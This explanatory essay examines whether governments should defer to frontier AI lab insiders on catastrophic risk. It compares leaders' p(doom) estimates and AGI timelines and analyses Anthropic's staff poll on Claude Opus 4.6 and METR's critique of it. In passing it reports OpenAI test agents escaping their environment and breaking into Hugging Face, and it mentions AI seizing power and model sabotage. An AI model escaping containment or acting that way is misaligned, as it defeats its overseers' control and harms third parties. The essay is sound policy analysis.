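# Disagreement among frontier AI insiders as evidence against deferring to them

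## What is the argument for deferring to AI insiders?

A few companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind. Many of their leaders and employees think AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Hubinger also said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

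Very few people outside Anthropic can see what Hubinger has seen. A legislator who reads his warning can take his word for it or try to work out the risk from public evidence. Some people favour taking his word, because lab staff see models and data that nobody else sees. On this view, other people and governments, including governments of countries with no such company, should adopt the staff's judgment of the danger. But lab staff disagree widely with one another, and how much that matters depends on the exact argument for trusting them.

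### What insiders can see

In this debate, access means being able to use unreleased models and to see internal data, incidents and plans that the public cannot. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science written for policymakers, developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. They also run models internally that outperform anything the public can use.

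That last gap can be large. In early September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Five days later, Axios reported, the company revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. During those five days, anyone who judged OpenAI's abilities by its newest public product would have underestimated them. Anthropic had disclosed a similar gap in the spring, when it held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could break into widely used operating systems and browsers. It gave the model to some 40 organisations to help them strengthen their defences, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

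The best picture of the rest comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they drew on performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. This matters to outsiders because many insiders fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

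METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the evaluators' conclusions but discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact, removed a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, and it means that goodwill alone will not close all of the gap in knowledge between insiders and everyone else. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the same problem for regulators. To oversee a model that a company uses only internally, they need its use cases, test results and incident reports, and companies have legitimate trade secrets in these areas.

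### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a current or recent leader or employee of a frontier lab. People who have left are former insiders, and their knowledge becomes dated once they leave. Insiders do very different jobs. In July 2026 staff across the industry signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, as well as a recruiter, a labour economist and an account executive who sells to the public sector.

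AI insiders do not all see the same things. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team at Anthropic that trains the base models behind Claude, commented next to his signature that the models do more of his team's work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. He sees this firsthand, whereas a salesperson at the same company may know little more about it than a careful newspaper reader. The argument for deferring to insiders because of their access therefore applies far better to some than to others, and job titles are a rough guide to which.

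### The argument, step by step

Put in full, the case for deference runs as follows.

1. Insiders have access, and access gives them evidence that outsiders lack.
2. Some of that evidence bears on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.
3. Insiders therefore judge the risk of catastrophe more reliably than outsiders do.
4. There is an insiders' judgment of that risk for outsiders to adopt.
5. So outsiders, governments included, should adopt it in place of their own.

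The argument's first claim, that insiders have private evidence, is hard to dispute, and its claim that this evidence bears on catastrophe is also strong. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anyone estimating the chance of losing control of AI would want to know how those agents behaved beforehand and which safeguards failed, and OpenAI held the records.

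It is less certain that better evidence gives insiders better judgment. That inference assumes that insiders can interpret the evidence they have and that they tell the public what they concluded. The argument also assumes that insiders share one judgment for others to adopt, and people who appeal to insiders often make this assumption without noticing.

The conclusion also covers only how big the risk is, not how much risk to accept. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, compared a 10% estimate to a head of safety at Boeing announcing one-in-ten odds of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. Someone could take a lab's 10% estimate on trust and still decide, as almost any airline passenger would, that the risk is far too high, while someone else could accept it and continue development for fear of a rival. When US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause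 in September 2026, he said it was because China would not pause either.

### Who relies on it

Hardly anyone sets out all five steps, and people tend to use only the part they need. Axios closed its September report by describing the calls for restraint as coming from "the people with the clearest view of how fast AI is advancing", which is the claim about access. It added in the same sentence that those people had the strongest incentives to keep the race going. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary on "Pacing the Frontier", Zvi Mowshowitz urged readers to take at least one thing from the signatures: many lab employees expect automated research to speed up soon and are terrified of the result. That is a claim about what insiders think, and he plainly meant readers to worry because insiders think it.

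Individual insiders have also appealed to their inside position. After OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, he published a 165-page essay series called "Situational Awareness". The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* presents it as a former employee's insider account of where AI is headed, including his view that AI matching human abilities by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

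Other insiders accept that they have information outsiders lack, but they want it shared, which would weaken the case for deferring to them. Five current and eight former staff signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. They wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about their systems' capabilities, safeguards and risks, and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. They proposed protecting employees who speak up so that the information gets out. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI similarly argued in his comment on the 2026 statement that democratic decisions are impossible if the public and policymakers lack the information to make them.

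Current practice leans toward deference. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy on risk thresholds, the levels of model ability at which a lab's own rules call for stronger safeguards or further analysis. If the company judges that a model has reached such a level and poses a serious unmitigated risk, it "aims" to share relevant information with government authorities. The evaluators gave this commitment half marks because it was vague. Under such a rule, a government learns of a danger after the company has decided that there is one, so the government is deferring to the company's judgment, whether or not it intends to.

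The stakes of deferring to insiders are highest between states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes 64.5% of the notable AI models developed in 2024 to the United States and 24.2% to China, so most governments have no frontier lab to question. Some proposals would nevertheless have states that host labs, or control the chips, set conditions for the rest. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), drawing on the nuclear non-proliferation regime, would tie access to advanced AI chips to having proper rules for frontier AI. According to the paper, states would join partly out of "shared concern about frontier risk", though big chip importers without such rules, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, could resent this condition.

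A state with no lab needs some basis for concern about AI, and the people best placed to provide it work for companies in the states that would set the terms. The proposal does not ask anyone to defer to these employees, but their evidence would still have to persuade other governments. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, was less worried about this when he signed the 2026 statement. He thought the United States and China would be enough to start with, and that other countries would "obviously be swayed" by their commitment. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an inequitable attempt to preserve US dominance. This is a reason to doubt Ball's prediction, because a government that suspects a rule of serving the interests of the states that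 host the labs has the same reason to suspect the risk estimate behind it.

Some outsiders refuse to take insiders on trust. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, a commentator in Fortune (2026) complained that he had offered no proof or specific examples for the public or regulators to act on. According to the argument for deference, this objection misses the point because the evidence is private and Coxon may not be free to share it. But the objection is fair in that deferring to insiders means accepting their claims without seeing the evidence.

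### What deference asks

The classic defence of believing something on another person's say-so is Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig argues that if person A has evidence for a claim, and person B has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, then it is rational for B to believe the claim, even if B could not follow A's evidence on seeing it. He notes that nobody has the time or talent to check everything. His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom could not say how a given number in it came about. He concludes that "the layman cannot rationally refuse to defer" to people he acknowledges as experts. On his view, the layman may raise objections, but only the experts can judge whether they are any good.

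Hardwig's layman mostly lacks training, but an outsider to a frontier lab may lack only access. A professor of machine learning, for example, could understand Anthropic's internal results but has not seen them. The difference matters because a company can grant access, as METR's 11 weeks show, but cannot grant twenty years of physics training. METR's work also fits Hardwig's account of how laymen check up on experts, which is by asking other experts. A reader who accepts METR's findings has good reasons to believe that METR has good reasons to believe something about Anthropic, so the reader still depends on experts, through a longer chain.

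Hardwig accepts that a layman may rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He thinks such suspicions matter more for laymen than among peers, because laymen, unlike peers, cannot test a biased expert's arguments. Insiders who sell the technology they are warning about, and often own shares in the company, invite this kind of doubt.

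Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) describes more exactly what people do with their own opinions when they defer. Baril's review of the book sets out the conditions, which Zagzebski adapts from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Under her preemption thesis, the authority's belief gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons" instead of being added to them. Had the authority believed the opposite, I would have had just as much reason to believe the opposite. Deference is justified by my conscientious judgment that I will do better by believing what the authority believes than by working it out myself. When I learn the belief from what the authority tells me, I need to trust the speaker's sincerity as well as their accuracy.

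Deferring to an expert differs from treating the expert's opinion as evidence. Suppose a minister has read the public research and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, and an insider she trusts puts it at 10%. If she defers, she adopts the insider's figure, whatever it is, and the research she read no longer affects her estimate. If she treats the figure as evidence, she weighs it with everything else she knows. A simple average of the two estimates would put her at 5.5%, and a good new paper could still change her mind.

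The argument for replacing one's own reasons with an expert's judgment is that mixing a worse judgment into a better one usually makes the better one worse. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) calls the thesis that we should do this a "Hobbesian approach" and argues that it has problematic results, and *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) rejects it as a general policy, even for restricted kinds of case. Counting expert opinion as evidence is a much weaker commitment. The minister only has to think she can learn something from the insider's opinion, not that the insider's judgment is better than hers, and she can listen to several insiders who contradict each other.

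### Where disagreement could break the argument

Deference requires a judgment to adopt. If the best-informed people at the labs give estimates many times apart, a minister advised to believe what the insiders believe still won't know which estimate to accept. Hardwig acknowledges this problem, writing that where experts disagree, the layman must suspend belief or, if that is impossible, settle on a belief on "some admittedly nonrational basis". He notes that ranking the experts and following the best can help, but that sometimes even the best disagree.

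One response to this disagreement is to look for a weaker claim that insiders share. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" agreed that there is a "real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They did not estimate how likely this is, and by one count that Mowshowitz reproduces, they made up about 4% of the combined workforce of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They also held very different views. One signatory at Anthropic, Jeremy Hadfield, commented that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Another, Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, called building smarter-than-human AI without knowing how to control it "insane and suicidal". A government that relied on what they agreed on would learn that it should prepare, but little about how urgently.

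Disagreement could also undermine the claim that access makes insiders more reliable. Zagzebski counts even thermometers as authorities in her sense. If three thermometers in one room read 5, 20 and 35 degrees, there is no single reading to adopt, and there is good reason to question the thermometers. Insiders who see much the same evidence and reach very different estimates raise a similar worry, that the evidence may not be very informative about what they are estimating. Some of METR's remarks point this way. Much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. For a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators worked from the company's private version of the report. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July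 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The argument for deferring to AI insiders requires only that they judge the risk better than outsiders, not that they judge it well. Insiders could disagree widely and still be closer to the truth, on the whole, than people who have never seen an unreleased model. Taking the median of the insiders' estimates would give a minister a single number to adopt, but it would not tell her whether the insiders can judge the risk any better than she can.

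## How far apart are insiders on the risk and the timing of advanced AI?

Interviewers often ask AI leaders for their p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing a catastrophe such as human extinction. On 17 September 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has put his p(doom) as high as 20%. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

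These estimates run from almost nothing to one in four. Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the speakers had different events and periods in mind.

### What leaders have said about catastrophe

Lists of p(doom) figures usually leave out the date, the occasion and the exact words. Some of the statements below come from a review by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that tracks how AI companies talk about extreme risk. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, discussed the danger with Amodei in Davos in January 2026, and the World Economic Forum published a transcript.

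The most exact figures come from Paul Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led its alignment research. In September 2026 he joined the board of the company's nonprofit foundation and its safety committee, as Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported.

| Who | Date and occasion | Estimate | Period | Condition | Source |
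|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 17 September 2025, Axios event in Washington | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | None | None | Axios |
| Elon Musk, chief executive of xAI | 2024, summit in Saudi Arabia | 10–20% that AI "goes bad" | None | None | Future of Life Institute |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board; former insider, left OpenAI in 2021 | September 2026, online statement | 4% and 15% for catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year and three years | None ("all-things-considered") | Christiano |
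| Paul Christiano | Same statement | Expects that "we will permanently lose control" | None | Superintelligence without better alignment | Christiano |
| Geoffrey Hinton, former insider, left Google in 2023 | In print by September 2026 | 10–20% for human extinction | None | None | Axios |
| Yann LeCun, former insider, left Meta in November 2025 | In print by September 2026 | No figure; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | None | None | Axios |
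| Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google | 2025, Lex Fridman's podcast | No figure; "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" | None | None | Axios |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | In print by September 2026, to Axios | No figure; "we are just sailing in unknown waters" | None | None | Axios |
| Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | 20 January 2026, Davos | No figure; safety is "a very tractable problem" | None | Enough "time and space" | World Economic Forum |
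| Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI | 2026, open letter with other leaders | No figure; warns of bioweapons made with AI | None | None | Axios |

Four of these nine people gave a number for the risk, and only Christiano said what period his covered. The statements without numbers can be read in very different ways. Pichai told Fridman in a single sentence that he was optimistic about the p(doom) scenarios and that the underlying risk was pretty high. A listener could take this to mean 3% or 30%.

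Altman's remarks have also changed over the years. In 2015 he said AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and in 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us". In his 2025 post "The Gentle Singularity", he expected living through the change to feel "impressive but manageable". The Future of Life Institute concluded that he had tempered his warnings. Converted to percentages, his remarks would probably differ from one another by more than Amodei's estimate differs from Musk's.

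### Why the percentages do not measure the same thing

Asked for his p(doom), which Axios explained to its readers as the chance that AI destroys humanity, Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could happen without humanity being destroyed. In an essay the following January, he worried about AI seizing power, autocratic states using it for repression and individuals creating bioweapons, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes*. He also told Axios that there was a 75% chance of things going "really, really well". The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a middling future, so he was probably sorting outcomes roughly into good and bad. A year later, Axios printed his 25% near Hinton's 10–20% for human extinction, but the two men could agree completely about extinction and still give those numbers.

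Estimates also differ in which routes to disaster they include. Christiano's percentages cover people losing control of AI. But when Axios asks AI leaders in private what worries them most, almost all name a deadly pathogen that a malicious person makes with AI's help. A leader who agrees with Christiano about loss of control but also counts that danger will give a higher figure. The bar for catastrophe varies too. In a survey of 272 researchers, it was one million deaths or $100 billion in damage, and some hurricanes have caused more damage than that.

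The period matters just as much. Hubinger's figure of over 10% covers a decade, while Christiano's are 4% for the first year and 15% over three, which implies nearly 6% a year in the second and third. If that rate continued, the total after ten years would be about 45%. If the danger ended after three years, because people had by then either lost control or secured it, the total would stay at 15%. Christiano gave no figure beyond three years, so comparing him with Hubinger over a decade takes some guesswork.

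The most misleading difference is in the conditions attached to the estimates. Christiano wrote that if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects us to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. Axios quoted this in its report on the extinction debate but left out his 4% and 15% estimates. A reader who took the quote as his overall forecast would think he was the most pessimistic person in the table, but it describes only what he expects in that scenario.

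If by "expect" he means 90%, and nearly all of his 15% three-year risk comes from this scenario, then he puts the chance that someone builds superintelligence without adequate alignment within three years at about one in six (15% divided by 90%). Another insider could agree with everything he says about that scenario but put the three-year risk near zero because they think superintelligence is twenty years away.

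Hassabis also spoke conditionally when he said in Davos that he was sure people would solve the technical problem if they had the time, the focus and the best minds working together. He added that they might not get those conditions, and that racing would make it much harder for companies to make their systems safe. His statement is compatible with Christiano's, though it sounds far more cheerful, because Hassabis was describing what happens if people have time and Christiano what happens if they build superintelligence before solving alignment.

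Amodei's 25% is also partly a forecast of how developers and governments will behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Two people with identical views of the technology could therefore give different percentages because one trusts Congress more. The estimates in the survey of 272 researchers also depended on what people do. The researchers put the chance of dangerous AI capabilities causing a catastrophe by 2030 at 12% if people make efforts to reduce the risk, and at more than 20% if they don't.

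The speakers themselves treat their numbers as rough. Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Christiano described his as a way of communicating "roughly how big I think the problem is". According to Axios, people inside a lab can use a p(doom) of 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If so, an insider who says 10% barely disagrees with one who says 20%.

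### How much of the gap remains

Once the definitions are matched, there is no clear evidence of a large disagreement among the people who give numbers. On the two assumptions above, Christiano's figures imply somewhere between a 15% and 45% chance of loss of control over a decade. If half of those cases ended in extinction, the chance of extinction would be roughly 8% to 22%, which is consistent with Hubinger's "over 10%". Amodei gives a higher figure than Hinton for a broader class of disasters, as one would expect if they agreed.

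But the same numbers would also fit a large disagreement. Amodei could put extinction at 2% and attribute the rest of his 25% to dictatorship and bioweapons, which would leave him five to ten times below Hinton. A remark on a conference stage isn't enough to tell how far apart they are. To find out, a minister would have to ask both men about the same event, over the same period and on the same assumptions about regulation.

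LeCun's disagreement is real on any definition. Someone who gives nuclear holocaust a 5% chance this century would take him to mean 1% or less for AI, at most a tenth of Hinton's lowest figure. LeCun has also called worries about AI's existential threat "complete B.S.", according to the Future of Life Institute. In 2024 he argued that people should have some idea how to build a machine cleverer than a house cat before they worry about superintelligence. His objection is mostly about whether anyone is close to building dangerous AI, so it concerns timing as much as danger.

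### When insiders expect advanced AI

A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Insiders often use artificial general intelligence (AGI) as that level, but they define it differently.

Amodei and Hassabis compared timelines in Davos on 20 January 2026 (the date given in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*, 2026). The moderator reminded Amodei that he had predicted that by 2026 or 2027 a model would be able to do everything a human can at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields. Amodei said he didn't think the prediction would turn out to be far off. Later he spoke of AI "better than humans at everything" in perhaps one to two years, or a little longer.

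Hassabis stood by a 50% chance, by the end of the decade, of a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have. In a separate talk that week he stressed "and I mean all", including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He also counts working robots. He told the Davos audience that his timeline was five to ten years, which is not entirely consistent with his 50% estimate because that range starts roughly where his 50% date falls.

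Press reports can make such forecasts sound firmer than they were. Kahn wrote that Amodei had told a Davos audience that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. In the World Economic Forum transcript, Amodei begins the forecast with "I don't know" and says "we might be" six to twelve months from models doing "most, maybe all" of that work.

Amodei and Hassabis largely agreed on why they differed. Amodei expects models that are good at coding and AI research to help build their successors, which would speed up development further. He acknowledged that chip manufacturing and training time would slow this loop, but found it very hard to see how it could take longer than a few years. Hassabis replied that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because people can check the output, while a chemist may have to run an experiment to find out whether a predicted compound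 works. He thought coming up with a good question or theory was much harder than answering a question, and that AI might lack one or two ingredients for it. Amodei said their disagreement came down to "how fast you close the loop on coding".

By May, Hassabis still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as possible, he told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). He had just told Google's developer conference that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity". He admitted the phrase was a little provocative and said he wanted governments and economists to prepare more urgently.

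In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "Powerful AI", his term for a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", was likely if scaling laws held for only another year or two. Scaling laws are the observed tendency of AI's abilities to grow with computing power. In September, he added in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer.

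OpenAI's leaders have set dates for the narrower goal of automating AI research. In an October 2025 livestream, Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, aimed for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). According to The Information, Pachocki's date for the AI researcher was March 2028.

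OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its first goal, an AI research intern, and was keeping the date for its second, an automated researcher. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision, according to Fortune (2026). Kahn reports that Altman has also said we are already beginning to slip past AGI towards superintelligence, so his date for AGI is years before Hassabis's.

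| Who | Milestone | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI better than humans at everything, working in a datacentre | January 2026: one to two years or a little longer, so about 2027–28 | June 2026: a year or two if scaling laws hold, so mid-2027 to mid-2028 | World Economic Forum; Amodei |
| Hassabis | Every human cognitive ability, and working robots | January 2026: 50% by the end of the decade; also five to ten years, so 2031–36 | May 2026: about 2030, possibly 2029 | World Economic Forum; Axios |
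| Altman and Pachocki | An AI researcher that sets its own questions | October 2025: 2028, with Pachocki naming March | September 2026: March 2028 | The Information; OpenAI |
| Christiano | Full automation of AI research | None | September 2026: several months to several years | Christiano |
| LeCun | Humanlike intelligence | January 2026: never with large language models | None | Kahn |

These estimates moved closer together during 2026, mainly because Hassabis's moved earlier. In January his dates were two to nine years later than Amodei's, depending on which of Hassabis's two statements one uses. By the middle of the year the gap was roughly one to three years. Amodei was still saying "a year or two" five months after Davos, so his implied date had moved slightly later, and OpenAI's had not changed.

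Some of the remaining gap comes from definitions. Amodei's milestone is AI geniuses in a datacentre, whereas Hassabis's also requires robots and AI that can invent major theories. Hassabis would presumably give an earlier date for Amodei's milestone, though he has not said how much earlier.

The stricter definition may be the wrong one for judging danger. Pachocki argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching all human abilities, as long as it surpasses enough of them. A government that planned around Hassabis's date could face the danger before then. Hassabis himself told Axios that society has only a few years left to prepare.

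OpenAI's internal figures partly support both Amodei and Hassabis. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June, which is the kind of acceleration Amodei predicted. But very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, which fits Hassabis's view that choosing the question is the hard part. People also had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI met its deadline for an AI intern, judged by its own definition and measurements.

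Christiano's forecast is the vaguest of these, and he called it extremely uncertain. He described OpenAI's prediction as full automation of AI research within 18 months, but OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision. Christiano wrote his statement when he joined the board and cited public evidence, whereas Pachocki cited "internal results" for his strong expectation that progress could continue at this speed into recursive self-improvement. They still reached similar conclusions about the next few years. Pachocki gave no probability of catastrophe, but he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

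LeCun's views remain far from all of theirs. He told an audience in Davos that language models succeed because "language is easy", and that without a "world model" AI cannot predict the consequences of its actions. He cited the lack of domestic robots as evidence. His start-up, AMI Labs, is trying to train world models on video. He said his doubts about language models had made him unpopular at a former employer that was spending tens of billions of dollars on them.

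### Who has not spoken

Most of the people in these tables are chief executives, whom journalists question far more often than they question engineers, and some companies' leaders seldom discuss the subject. The tables are therefore not a random sample of insiders. The Future of Life Institute found in late 2025 that Anthropic's leaders raise extreme risks regularly and OpenAI's sometimes do. Google DeepMind's leaders often discuss them in interviews, but the leaders of its parent company do not. At a 2025 summit in Paris, Pichai said the biggest risk could be missing out.

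Meta's leaders rarely address extreme risks. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, has described AI deception as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks", though he worries about an untrustworthy government or company getting very strong AI. At xAI, the warnings come from Elon Musk personally rather than from the company.

Leaders of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have said little. DeepSeek's silence is weak evidence about what its staff think, because the Chinese government reportedly told the company not to speak to the media without approval. The head of another Chinese developer, Z.ai, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe.

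Insiders who speak publicly may also hold back. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026). A government that averaged the numbers in the first table would be relying on four people: the chief executives of Anthropic and xAI; Hinton, who has left the industry; and Christiano, who had been away from OpenAI for five years. None of them works for Google DeepMind, Meta or a Chinese lab.

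## What did Anthropic's staff say when asked whether a model had reached a risk threshold?

Public estimates are hard to compare because they use different definitions. Asking several insiders the same question about the same model avoids this problem. Anthropic did this in early 2026, when it polled 16 of its technical staff about Claude Opus 4.6. It published the results in the model's system card, the document in which a lab reports a model's abilities and safety tests. METR later reviewed the poll and saw the questions. This is the best-documented case of lab staff judging the same model.

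### The threshold and the question

The threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. According to Anthropic, a model that can do much of AI research on its own could speed up progress so much that the company's methods of assessing and reducing risk no longer work. Once a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic must identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it has reduced those risks to an acceptable level.

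Anthropic had previously relied on automated tests to show that its models fell short of the risk threshold, but Opus 4.6 passed most of them. In one, the model had to speed up a piece of software. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours, and Opus 4.6 achieved 427-fold with an experimental set-up. Since the tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, Anthropic based its decision mainly on what its staff thought.

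Anthropic asked them whether there was a more than 50% chance that three months of improvements to the model's scaffolding and tooling would make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users, but this one deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance, because heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. Anthropic acknowledged a drawback, which is that people who have not used a model much can hardly have an informed opinion of it.

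Anthropic set no pass mark for the poll in advance. It expected that staff in most or all of its research areas would give many positive answers about a model past the threshold. The poll was meant to inform the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### How five dissenters became none

Eleven of the 16 said such a replacement was unlikely within three months. Three thought it likely and two thought it was already possible, so nearly a third of the sample put the model at or near the threshold.

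Some of these five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or saying it barely made them more productive. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then summarised the poll by saying that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could become a replacement within three months.

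Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because someone who says a model can already replace a junior colleague but can't get through a week's work has probably misread something. But nobody went back to the eleven who had answered "unlikely". If two of them had imagined a harder threshold than the real one, such as a researcher who never needs supervision, their answers went uncorrected. Because Anthropic checked only the alarming answers, the follow-up could lower their number but not raise it, however fair the conversations were.

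METR then found that the number was wrong. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic had counted this person as a no, and told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it more accurate to say that one participant had not answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. In its May 2026 summary of the review, METR called the miscount a significant issue. It dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

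### What METR thought of the poll

METR's more serious objection was to the answer options. The lowest one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so researchers had to choose it whether they thought the chance was 1% or 49%. If all 16 had believed the chance was 45%, Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result. METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

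METR also objected to the survey's wording. Anthropic had titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the stricter safety level that might follow, and told participants at the top that it was one of the main inputs in deciding whether that level applied. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months, so employees could tell which answer the company expected. METR rated this a minor problem, along with the small sample and the one-sided follow-up. It had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

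The sample size matters more than "minor" suggests for judging what Anthropic's staff as a whole believed. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random and had all truly answered no, up to about one in six of their colleagues could still have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level. They were not chosen at random, which makes the poll weaker evidence still.

METR also doubted that full automation was the right thing to ask about. Research could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. Every respondent could then correctly say that the model had not replaced a researcher, but the danger Anthropic was worried about could still occur.

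METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, mainly because METR had tested the model itself and the public had used it for months without any credible report of it automating a scientific field. Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

This is a problem for the argument that outsiders should defer to insiders because of their access. The insiders' opinions were the weakest part of the evidence, and anyone could see that there were no alarming reports. METR found some of Anthropic's private material useful, including examples of the model's mistakes, but not sufficient. However, months of public use can reassure people only after a release, and when Anthropic had to decide in February, its staff were among the few people who had worked with the model.

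Anthropic could have vetoed the sharply critical review but let it through. METR says that nothing was redacted and that it wants future reviews to be free of a general veto. Anthropic's own account of the poll was franker than the "0 of 16" result suggests. The company described the case for ruling out the threshold as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models in the near future could well cross it. It also published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, as it had promised to do once a model crossed the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz summed up the decision to go ahead based on an employee survey with the word "Yikes", though he added that every other company's system was worse.

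### Asking again about a stronger model
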